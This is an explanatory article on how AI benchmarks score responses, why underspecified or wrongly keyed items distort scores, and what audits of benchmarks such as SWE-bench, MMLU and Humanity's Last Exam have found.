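# Underspecified benchmark items that admit several reasonable readings, and how to score them

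## How a benchmark turns a response into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring method, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Developers compare models by their benchmark scores, and some base safety judgments partly on them. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a coding benchmark that the company uses as one measure of how autonomously its models can act.

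Most benchmarks store an answer to each question and give a point to any response that agrees with it. If a question has two reasonable readings and the stored answer fits only one, a response based on the other reading earns no point, even though it might deserve one. Benchmark builders have dealt with such underspecified questions by deleting them, rewriting them, or accepting several answers, and their choice affects the scores.

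### Items, keys and graders

An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark, together with whatever decides whether a response passes. The term is standard in educational testing. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, a large American testing organization, likewise includes in an item the question, any material that goes with it, and the answer choices or scoring rules. The scoring rules belong in the definition because even a clear question makes a bad item if its scoring rules are bad.

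The *key* is the answer, reference solution or test suite that the benchmark treats as correct. A *grader* is the procedure that checks a response against the key and gives it a mark, most often 1 or 0. The benchmark's score is usually the percentage of items passed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, as a worked example. The key to each problem is a number, and the grader checks whether the model's final answer equals it. People read the percentage as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning, although the grader does not check the reasoning.

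### Four common graders

Exact match is the simplest grader and the most common. Suppose an item asks how many bridges cross a town's river, and the key is "7". A program compares the response with the key character by character, perhaps after ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. It accepts "7" and rejects "8", but it also rejects "seven" unless it is programmed to recognize number words. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3 percent used exact match and 40.7 percent used nothing else.

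The method takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it rejects correct answers in formats it doesn't expect. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether misleading hints throw models off. In one run, the grading program marked 154 of 400 responses correct without a hint and none of 400 with a wrong hint, which looked like a large effect. When the researchers read the responses, they found that every rejected one contained the correct answer followed by a citation marker. The prompt had asked for the marker, but the grading program treated it as part of the answer. Once the researchers deleted the markers, all 800 responses passed and the difference disappeared.

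Rounding causes the same kind of trouble. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that rejected "96.12" because the key was "96.124991…". The item came from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which models reproduce published research results. Fixing this and other faults and using a less restrictive software setup raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42 to 95 percent, so rounding explains only part of the increase.

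One fix is to pass any response that contains the key, but Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that this also passes responses that should fail. If the key is "7", then "Not 7" passes, and so does a response that lists every number from 1 to 20.

Multiple choice avoids most of these problems by supplying the answers in advance. For example, an item might ask which of four animals is a mammal and offer (A) trout, (B) bat, (C) sparrow and (D) gecko. The grader compares the model's letter with the key, B. About 40 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used this format for at least some items. The item's writer has to make sure that all the wrong options, which testing specialists call distracters, are actually wrong. If the writer swaps the trout for a whale, the item has two correct options, but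 the key still lists only B. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) uses a model to screen items for this fault. The model is given the question, the candidate answers and the keyed answer, and must name any other candidate that is also fully correct, not merely related or partly true. The format's other weakness is guessing, since a model that picks at random among four options will get about a quarter of the items right.

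Benchmarks usually grade programming tasks with hidden unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code on a chosen input and check the output. Suppose the task is to write a function `average(numbers)` that returns the mean of a list, and the benchmark has two tests that the model never sees: `average([2, 4])` must return 3, and `average([])` must return 0. Here the key is the pair of tests. A careful programmer might well make the function report an error for an empty list, since it has no mean, and that solution fails the second test. A useless function that returns 0 for an empty list and 3 for any other list passes both. Zhu and colleagues recommend that people check the tests by hand and that benchmark builders also measure the tests' quality, for example by how much of the code the tests exercise.

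When a task has no single correct response, benchmarks use a judge with a *rubric*, a set of scoring rules. For example, a rubric for a short reply to a customer whose parcel is late might give one point for an apology and one for a new delivery date, but no points at all if the reply promises a refund the company does not offer. The judge may be a person or another language model. Bean and colleagues found model judges in 17.1 percent of benchmarks and human ratings in 13.0 percent. Anthropic's guide describes model judges as flexible and able to handle open-ended work, but their verdicts can vary between runs and need calibration against human experts, who are slow and expensive.

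A rubric also leaves room for judgment, unlike a string comparison. One judge may count "we regret the delay" as an apology and another may not, so researchers have several people mark the same responses independently and compare the results. The degree to which their labels match is called *inter-annotator agreement*. Researchers often report it as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, so that 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

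### Coding tasks built from GitHub

Much of the evidence on underspecified items comes from one family of coding benchmarks, which takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. An *issue* on GitHub is a post that reports a bug or requests a feature. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge code changes into a project, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*, and other contributors can discuss and review the changes first.

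A pull request may reflect decisions that the original issue does not contain. In an example from GitHub's documentation, a reader found that blue text on a blue banner was illegible and opened an issue suggesting a different background. People discussed it and agreed on what to do, and only then would a contributor write the pull request.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this record into a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that also changed the project's test files. They then split each pull request in two. The changes to the tests became the grader's material. The remaining changes became the *gold patch*, the human-written reference solution. (A patch is a file that specifies which lines of code to add and which to remove.)

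To find out which tests mattered, the researchers ran them on the old code, applied the gold patch, and ran them again. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass after the patch, so they check whether a solution fixes the problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both times, so they check that a solution has not broken anything that used to work. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test. The typical task has exactly one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and the typical gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function.

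In an invented example, the issue reads, "`parse_date('3/4/2021')` crashes. It should return a date." The gold patch makes the function return April 3, 2021. A fail-to-pass test checks for that date, and a pass-to-pass test checks that `parse_date('2021-04-03')`, which never crashed, still works.

The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests or the gold patch. It writes a patch, and the benchmark's software applies it to the old code and runs both sets of tests. All of them must pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a patch that fixes most of the problem scores zero, the same as no patch.

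The tests in SWE-bench come from the same pull request as the gold patch. They were meant to check that one fix, but SWE-bench uses them to judge other attempts at the same issue. Jimenez and colleagues foresaw part of the problem and removed tasks whose tests call a function or class introduced by the gold patch, because the issue seldom gives the name and no solver could be expected to guess it. They also wanted models to be free to find solutions that differ from the reference. OpenAI examined whether the remaining tests allow that freedom when it had programmers screen tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500.

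*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists later benchmarks that extend the format to Java and other languages, issues with images, and longer and harder tasks.

### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader can mark a valid response wrong (a *false negative*), like "seven" in the bridge example, or mark an invalid response right (a *false positive*), like the useless averaging function.

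Suppose a model gives 100 responses, and experts who read them all agree that 60 are valid and 40 are not. An automatic grader marks the same 100, with these results:

| | Grader marks right | Grader marks wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid responses | 45 | 15 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Invalid responses | 5 (false positives) | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of the responses marked right that really are valid: 45 of 50, or 0.90. *Recall* is the share of the valid responses that the grader marks right: 45 of 60, or 0.75. F1 combines the two in a single number, their harmonic mean, which lies nearer the lower of them:

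F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82

The benchmark would report 50 percent for a model whose true score is 60 percent. The two kinds of error partly cancel in that total, so a score can be about right even when the grader misjudges many individual responses.

The same arithmetic applies when an item accepts more than one answer and a single response lists several. Precision is then the share of the listed answers that the item accepts. Recall, also called *coverage* in this setting, is the share of the accepted answers that the response lists.

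Published error figures use different denominators and are easy to confuse. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected about 226,000 answers to math problems that a rule-based checker had rejected, and had two language models re-mark them. Both models judged 38.5 percent of the answers correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and confirmed all but one. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation. The 38.5 percent is a share of the rejected answers, so the matching figure in the table is 30 percent (15 of 50), not the 25 percent of valid responses that the grader there rejects.

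*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grader errors, reports average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 for rule-based checkers on mathematics, with precision of at least 0.99. These checkers hardly ever pass a wrong answer, but they reject about one right answer in ten. On general-science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58, so they may reject more right answers than they accept.

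Errors from false positives can be just as large. Zhu and colleagues examined τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that does nothing passes because the ticket is unchanged. A program that returned only empty responses scored 38 percent on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

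### The assumption behind a single key

Any reader would agree that "seven" is correct when the answer key says "7", so a grader that rejects it has made a mistake that a better program would fix. The table of errors above likewise assumes that experts agree on which 60 responses are valid. Anthropic's guide defines a good task as one where two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether a response passes.

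In the date example, the gold patch parses "3/4/2021" as April 3, as most Europeans would. An American programmer could fix the crash just as cleanly by returning March 4, but that fix would fail the fail-to-pass test. A better way of comparing dates would not help, because the two fixes follow different readings of the issue.

Scoring with a single key therefore assumes that every competent reader would interpret the item the same way. *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous questions about company filings, illustrates how much the choice of key can affect a score. Each question has a default reading, which is the headline figure a non-expert would assume, and an intended reading, which is what the person asking has in mind. GPT-4o scored 37.0 percent when the key recorded the default reading and 12.1 percent when it recorded the intended one.

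## What makes an item underspecified

An American programmer who fixes the date bug by returning March 4 fails because of a choice that the issue left open. The task is *underspecified*, meaning that a competent person could use the material given to understand what it requires in at least two ways, or *readings*, that call for different responses. This causes harm when the answer key accepts only some of those responses. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) defines an ambiguous question in nearly the same way, as one whose wording allows several valid interpretations while the key has a single answer.

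### Testing the definition on cases

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool that uses a language model to inspect benchmark tasks for faults. One fault is illustrated by the prompt "sort the records", where the test accepts only descending order by a secondary field that the prompt never names. Suppose the records are customers with names and order dates. One programmer sorts by name from A to Z, and another puts the newest order first. Both have followed the prompt, but their outputs differ, so at least one of them fails the test. If the file held a single customer, the prompt would be just as vague, but every reading would produce the same output, so the vagueness would not affect anyone's score.

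Some items are underspecified because conventions differ. "How many natural numbers are smaller than 5?" can be answered 5 or 4, because textbooks differ on whether 0 is a natural number. The question is no longer underspecified if it appears in a chapter that defines the natural numbers as starting at 1. An item is also not underspecified if everyone in the field follows the same convention, which is why 20 is not a reasonable answer to 2 + 3 × 4. Truong and colleagues found harmful cases in GSM8K, where some word problems leave units or timing unclear and readers have to supply an assumption.

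Other answers depend on the date. Truong and colleagues found that some medical questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, ask about rankings, such as what is "second most common", and that the answers vary by place, institution and year. If a question names no year or country, each reader can assume a different one. "Who is the current mayor of Chicago?" has one natural reading, but its stored answer becomes wrong when a new mayor takes office.

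A far-fetched reading should not count, because almost every sentence has one and almost every item would then be underspecified. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, has a prompt in mock-Australian slang that asks for a graphic-novel character, "a South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". Truong and colleagues class it as ambiguous because some models wrote about actual birds. That label is doubtful, since "bird" is common slang for a woman and the prompt goes on to call the character "one crafty sheila". The item's fault is in its scoring. It tests whether models will produce harmful stereotypes, and the models that missed the slang scored better, presumably because a story about an actual bird doesn't stereotype people.

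A question can also have no reasonable reading, and accepting more answers would not fix it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives the example "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" The question comes from SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark that deliberately includes unanswerable questions. A worker apparently produced it by changing "is" to "isn't".

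### Faults that look similar

Small changes to the sorting task produce most of the faults that people confuse with underspecification, along with one item that has no fault:

| What the prompt asks for | What the test requires | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the customers | Newest order first | Underspecified |
| Sort the customers by name, A to Z | Z to A | Wrong key |
| Sort ten billion customers by name, A to Z, on a small laptop | A to Z | Difficult, but sound |
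| Print the customers by name, A to Z | The same list with an extra line break at the end | One answer in two forms |
| Name a customer who ordered in May | "Ann", although Bob also ordered in May | Several correct answers to one clear question |
| Write a function that sorts customers by name, A to Z | A function called `sort_az` | Overly strict test |

An item has a wrong key if the key doesn't match the answer under any reasonable reading. One question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark about images, shows an Annunciation by the painter Fra Angelico and asks what kind of place he made it for. The key is "royal palace". Wang and colleagues note that he painted it for a Dominican convent in Florence, and "religious institution" is among the options. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a coding example from SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark in the style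 of SWE-bench. In this task, an operator should return "true" when a value is not in a list. The tests come from a version of the project that had the operator backwards, so they pass only if it returns "false" for the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4].

Researchers cannot tell a difficult item from one with a wrong key by response data alone, so someone has to read the item. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags items where the stronger models tend to disagree with the key. Some of those keys are wrong, but others are right and the question has a wrong option that attracts strong models.

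Whether a failure shows that an item is underspecified depends on why the solver failed. Wang and colleagues find no fault in a task that developers understand but struggle to do, because those who fail lack skill, time or insight rather than misinterpreting the task. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, which the company gave to the developers who screened SWE-bench in 2024, also separate difficulty from vagueness. The instructions ask developers to estimate how long each fix would take. If an issue is too vague to solve, developers should imagine that someone has clarified *what* the solution must do and left only the *how* open.

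Two scoring problems can be fixed without deciding what the question means. When one answer has two forms, such as "seven" and "7", only the comparison program needs fixing. When a clear question has several correct answers, the benchmark needs a longer answer set or a program that checks for the required property.

### When the test is too strict

Overly strict tests are much harder to separate from underspecified prompts. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, the solver must set up QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, so that other software can send it keystrokes. QEMU offers several ways to do this, including network connections and sockets, which are special files that programs use to exchange messages. The test fails any solution that does not provide a socket at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, but the prompt mentions neither that path nor the type of connection.

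Wang and colleagues classify this as a fault in the prompt, but they suggest two repairs. The benchmark's builders could state the path in the prompt, or they could make the test look for whatever connection the solver has set up. Because either repair would be enough, the fault lies in the mismatch between task and test, and assigning it to one side is partly a matter of taste. Another test in the same benchmark accepts software built with make but rejects valid versions built with its rival, cmake. Wang and colleagues classify that as a fault in the test, although an extra sentence in the prompt would also fix it.

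OpenAI has changed its label for tests that check functions the task never mentions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls them "wide test cases", while *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro from later that year, calls the same category "underspecified prompts".

A task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has both a vague issue and badly scoped tests, and OpenAI's instructions to its developers use it as the example of each. A user reports that a setting called `copy` has no effect and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" One reasonable solver might make the setting work, and another might conclude that it is obsolete and retire it. The test requires a warning that the setting is going away, with the exact wording that, OpenAI notes, the project's developers settled on in a discussion the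 solver never sees. A solver could reasonably decide to retire the setting after reading the issue, but could not work out the required wording from it.

A mismatch can also occur without any ambiguity. An issue in SymPy, a mathematics library, reports that a function misses one root of an equation. The original pull request fixed three separate problems, and OpenAI found that the tests cover all three. The issue has one reasonable reading, but a solver who fixes only the problem it describes fails the tests. This is a *hidden requirement*, something a solution needs in order to pass but that the task doesn't state and a competent reader couldn't infer.

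### How much should a solver work out?

Whether a reading is reasonable depends on how much the solver should work out before choosing it. Wang and colleagues imagine giving only the prompt to five experienced developers. The task is sound if most of them could reliably write a solution that passes the tests. It has a minor fault if a developer could reach the expected solution only with deliberate work, such as searching the project's history or reading manuals, and a major fault if no amount of expertise would be enough.

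OpenAI expects more of the solver. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the AI agents that inspected the tasks could search each project's code, because nearby code and the project's conventions often resolve an ambiguity. OpenAI reserves the term "true underspecification" for ambiguity that such a search does not resolve. Its 2024 instructions similarly described an engineer who has the whole codebase but cannot ask anyone for clarification.

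The two standards lead to different conclusions about the date bug if the project already has a function that prints Christmas Day as 25/12/2020. Five developers who saw only the issue would probably disagree about 3/4/2021, so the task is faulty by the prompt-only standard. But anyone who opens the code can see that the project puts the day first. By OpenAI's standard, April 3 is then the only reasonable answer, and the programmer who returned March 4 made a mistake by not checking the code.

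The gap is narrower in practice because Wang and colleagues are inconsistent. Their thought experiment allows only the prompt, but the rubric they give the auditing model also allows the provided files and standard knowledge of the field. An auditor who followed the thought experiment would probably report a minor fault in the date task, while one who used the provided files might report none.

OpenAI's standard suits coding tasks better because the solver receives the code, and a competent programmer would use it. For a trivia question, the two standards are nearly the same, since the solver gets only the prompt.

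The broader standard is vulnerable to hindsight. A large project may print dates day-first in one file and month-first in another, and an auditor who knows the reference solution can easily treat the file that agrees with it as the convention. OpenAI's human reviewers faced this risk because they read the tests and the gold patch before judging each task. Having several people attempt the task without seeing the reference solution would be a better check, though it would take more work. Auditors who agree on what every prompt, file and test in a benchmark contains can still report different fault rates if they apply different standards.

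### Why failing a reasonable reading is unfair

When OpenAI screened SWE-bench, it asked whether each issue was "underspecified and hence unfair to be testing on". The "hence" stands for an argument with several steps:

1. A benchmark score should reflect the ability that the benchmark's builders set out to measure.
2. Two systems with equal ability can adopt different reasonable readings of an item.
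3. Nothing in the material tells either system which reading the key follows.
4. The grader passes one system and fails the other.
5. The difference in their marks therefore does not reflect the ability, and the comparison is unfair.

Anthropic's guide gives benchmark builders a rule: everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. In its example, a task asks for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests check only one location. An agent could write a correct script and still fail because it saved the file somewhere else.

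Ambiguity can systematically lower some systems' scores, so its effect is not always the noise that the guide describes. For example, a system that always reads dates the American way will fail every item whose key puts the day first. A large benchmark would still rank systems fairly well if each lost a few points by chance, but systematic losses can distort the ranking. OpenAI also found evidence that models trained on the problems are more likely to pass underspecified tests, because they have learned details that the prompt leaves out. Their passes may therefore reflect memory instead of programming skill.

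### The objection from real work

A critic can deny the second step. Real requests are full of gaps, and working out what someone wants is part of an engineer's skill, so perhaps the system that chose the answer key's reading was the better one. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, accepts that SWE-bench Verified had to select its tasks carefully, but notes that this makes the benchmark a somewhat biased sample of programming. Its issues are clear and its solutions unambiguous, while most engineers face messier work.

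The critic is right about items where the evidence points to one reading. A system that finds 25/12/2020 in the code and draws the right conclusion has shown skill. But by OpenAI's standard that item is not underspecified, so there is no reason to remove it. Skill is not enough when the evidence leaves several readings open. For example, a system can't infer the path `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock` from a request for "external keyboard control".

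Cases are harder when the evidence favors one reading without ruling out the others. If 80 percent of people who ask for a sorted customer list want it sorted by name, sorting by name is a good guess, and a system that makes such guesses will satisfy more users over time. An answer key that accepts only one reading could measure this ability if it followed the reading most users intend. Keys taken from pull requests don't guarantee this, because the developers may not have chosen the most likely reading of the original issue.

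Good engineers can also handle a vague request by asking which order the customer wants, or by sorting by name and stating that assumption. SWE-bench gives no credit for either, because the solver has nobody to ask and the unit tests don't check any explanation that comes with the code.

Measuring this skill therefore requires a grader designed for it, such as a simulated user who answers questions or a rubric that gives credit for stating an assumption. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* instead uses 100 tasks with realistic instructions, expects code that fits the project's existing conventions, and has six evaluation gates for each task. Its leaderboard reports separate "basic" and "tasteful" solve rates. Claude Opus 5.5, in first place, had a basic rate of 61.8 percent and a tasteful rate of 39.3 percent.

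## How often audits find ambiguous and wrongly keyed items

Several research teams have audited benchmarks to find out how often items are ambiguous or wrongly keyed. Most had people or AI models read the items, and one looked for suspicious patterns in models' answers. The rates they reported range from a few percent to more than 40 percent. Benchmarks differ in quality, but the teams also counted different things, so their rates can't be meaningfully added or averaged.

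### Audits by human readers

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts re-read 5,700 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, 100 from each of its 57 subjects. The experts searched for each question's original source, such as a textbook, and then went through a fixed series of checks. They asked whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the key named that option. After weighting each subject by its size, the researchers estimated that 6.49 percent of MMLU's questions are faulty:

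| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Key names the wrong option | 1.42% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

About 2 percent of MMLU items are wrongly keyed, including those with no correct option, where any key must be wrong. The true figure may be slightly higher, because an unclear question with a wrong key counts only as unclear.

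The share of underspecified questions is harder to work out. Some unclear questions have no usable reading, such as one in econometrics that refers to an "equation 16" it doesn't include. Some underspecified questions were probably counted in a different row. In professional law, 11 of the 100 sampled questions had more than one correct option, and Gema and colleagues note that the questions assume American law without saying so.

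Virology drew the most attention, because 57 of the 100 questions checked were faulty and 33 had the wrong option in the key. But virology supplies only 166 questions, about 1 percent of the exam. When three experts labeled the same questions, they also agreed less about virology, with a Cohen's kappa for the type of fault of 0.67, compared with 0.96 in formal logic.

The researchers released their labels as MMLU-Redux. They did not rewrite the ambiguous questions or replace the wrong keys, so anyone who uses the set has to decide which faults to filter out.

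The MIT paper *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* introduces *platinum benchmarks*, which are meant to make a perfect score possible. The researchers took samples from fifteen older benchmarks, gave every question to several leading models, and read only the questions that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and deleted questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, since many of these had no simple fix. One deleted problem from GSM8K begins with ten cattle stalls and later mentions "the twenty stalls".

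On the fourteen benchmarks without images, the researchers deleted 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected 26 answer keys. Of the deleted questions, 193 came from three reading-comprehension benchmarks, largely because they were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer. On the other eleven, the researchers deleted 117 of 2,312 questions, or 5 percent, and corrected 10 keys.

The researchers point out that these counts are minimums, because nobody inspects an ambiguous question if every model's answer matches the key.

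### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions, written by experts in dozens of subjects. The research organization FutureHouse used an AI research agent and outside experts to check the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent. FutureHouse classed the remaining 20 percent, the group closest to underspecified items, as "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depends on interpretation.

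An error rate of 30 percent is very high for questions written by experts. Ríos blames the selection process, because the organizers wanted questions that the best models of the time would fail. A question with a wrong key passes that filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. The exam's expert reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

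*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the written explanation, and several models attempted the question eight times. A second group of experts then made the final decision. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain.

The repaired group appears to include questions where only the explanation was wrong, which doesn't affect a model's score. The uncertain group includes many questions from the humanities and other fields where the team had no reliable way to settle the answer. The two groups together therefore don't show that nearly three quarters of the exam is faulty.

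Among the questions that failed the first check, most had valid wording but only about half had a valid answer. A plainly incorrect answer was the most common answer fault in all five subjects the team repaired, making up roughly 70 percent of these faults in chemistry and 97 percent in biology and medicine. Wrong keys therefore seem to be a bigger problem than ambiguity in this exam, unlike in the platinum benchmarks.

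Auditors can disagree about whether an item is ambiguous or wrongly keyed. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes text and a larger model accepts or rejects it. The question asks what fraction of the proposals should be accepted if the same model is used for both roles. The original key was "less than 1", because rounding on real hardware makes the two copies differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the mathematical answer, and recorded the old key as incorrect. Another auditor might have called the question underspecified, since it could be about the algorithm in theory or how it runs on real hardware.

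### An AI model as the auditor

Experts are expensive, so other teams have models read the items first. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) had two models rate questions from Arabic benchmarks on ten yes-or-no criteria. Native speakers reviewed a question if either model gave it less than 7 out of 10 or if the two models disagreed strongly. The team discarded 436 of the 14,163 questions in ArabicMMLU, about 3 percent. Wrong or missing keys were the most consequential fault they found across the benchmarks. This screen can easily miss a question with only one serious fault. For example, a question that both models rate as ambiguous but otherwise sound gets 9 out of 10, so no native speaker reviews it.

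Auto Benchmark Audit, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, also uses a model but has it investigate each task. It works in two stages:

1. A collector agent downloads the benchmark and writes a program that puts every task into the same format. The record for each task contains the prompt and the reference answer, along with the locations of the tests and any other files.
2. An auditor agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, opens those files and compares what the prompt asks for with what the grader requires. It reports each fault with a category, a severity, the evidence, an explanation of why the fault matters and a suggested repair.

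The *instruction* category covers prompts that are ambiguous, misleading or missing information. The *environment* category covers software or files that conflict with the task, such as when the prompt requires a program that isn't installed. The *evaluation* category covers wrong answer keys and tests that are too strict or have low coverage. Severity is 0 for a sound task, 1 for a minor fault and 2 for a major fault that expertise can't overcome.

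In *static mode*, the auditor reads only the task and its grader; in *trajectory mode*, it also reads records of AI agents attempting the task. A static audit costs about 60 cents per task, or about $300 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

Wang and colleagues applied the static mode to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were ones that at least two of five AI developers had cited when releasing new models. The rest came from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The auditor reported a major fault in 25.7 percent of tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1 percent.

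| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Major fault | Minor faults only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
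| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |

A few benchmarks with very high fault rates strongly affect these averages. In medicine, the auditor reported major faults in 411 of 500 tasks from MedChain, 195 of 200 from ClinBench and 179 of 200 from CGBench. Those three benchmarks account for nearly half of the medical tasks with a major fault. When almost every task in a benchmark has a major fault, the most likely explanation is a single shared flaw that the auditor counted repeatedly. That flaw might come from the way the collector agent prepared the files. By contrast, the auditor found major faults in only 5 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

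The auditor also reported major faults in 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, or 27 percent. This is close to FutureHouse's figure, but the two don't confirm each other because FutureHouse counted answers in two subjects that the literature contradicts, while the auditor counted every kind of major fault in all subjects.

### Why instruction faults lead in mathematics and science

Instruction faults made up 65 percent of the major faults in mathematics and 69 percent in science. Evaluation faults, including wrong keys, accounted for more than a quarter. Most of these tasks use exact match or multiple choice, so there is almost no software environment that could conflict with the prompt, and comparing an answer with the key can go wrong in only a few ways. The faults are therefore mostly in the question or the key.

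Instruction faults can make up most of the faults in a mathematics benchmark without its questions being unusually vague. In IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, more than 90 percent of the faults concerned instructions, but only 14 of the 400 problems had a major fault of any kind. In safety benchmarks, evaluation faults made up 51 percent of faults, because responses are often judged by models or rubrics, which can be unreliable. The auditor may well still have found more instruction faults per task in safety benchmarks than in mathematics, since it reported far more faults overall in safety benchmarks.

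### How far to trust the 25.7 percent

Wang and colleagues had people review samples of the AI auditor's findings. In static mode, the reviewers fully agreed with 73 percent of 56 major findings, or 91 percent if partly correct findings count. In trajectory mode, they fully agreed with 92 percent of 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified.

In one published example, reviewers rejected an auditor's finding about a task that involved filling in a table of AI models and their sources, with preference given to official websites and code repositories. The reference answer for one model was a personal copy of the code, so the auditor concluded that nobody who followed the instructions could pass.

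The 25.7 percent flag rate comes from static mode, so the relevant precision is 73 percent. Multiplying the two suggests that the auditor correctly flagged a major fault in roughly 19 percent of all tasks. The precision estimate is based on only 56 findings, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 83 percent, which would put the result between about 15 and 21 percent.

The calculation also treats findings as if they were tasks. The auditor reported 14,024 major findings in 8,819 tasks, and a task with three findings is still faulty if two of them are wrong, so 19 percent is somewhat too low. More seriously, the reviewers' sample came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of them medical or safety benchmarks, so no human checked the findings behind the two highest rates in the table.

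The auditor also misses faults, which would put the true rate above the reported one. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed repairs without having seen the audit, and Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate faults that those repairs addressed. In trajectory mode, the auditor had found 14 of the 21, or 17 counting partial matches. Static mode probably misses more, since on benchmarks audited in both modes it caught on average only 53 percent of the major faults that trajectory mode reported.

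It is safe to conclude that major faults are common in current benchmarks. The audit gives no separate rate for underspecified items, because its 25.7 percent figure also includes wrong answer keys, bad tests and broken software environments.

### Finding bad items from models' answers

Researchers can also look for bad items without reading them. Stronger models should agree with a correct key more often than weaker models do, so if they agree less often, the key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, by Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the software company Writer, uses this idea to score each item.

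*Item response theory* is a set of statistical methods from educational testing. It uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is and how each question behaves. Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters per item:

P(y = 1) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- *P(y = 1)* is the probability that a model's answer agrees with the key.
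- *θ* (theta) is the model's ability. The scale is set so that the average model is at about 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.
- *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the probability is halfway between its lowest and highest values.
- *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the probability changes near that point.
- *c* is the floor, the probability for an extremely weak model. With four options and pure guessing, it is 0.25.
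- *d* is the ceiling, the probability for an extremely strong model.

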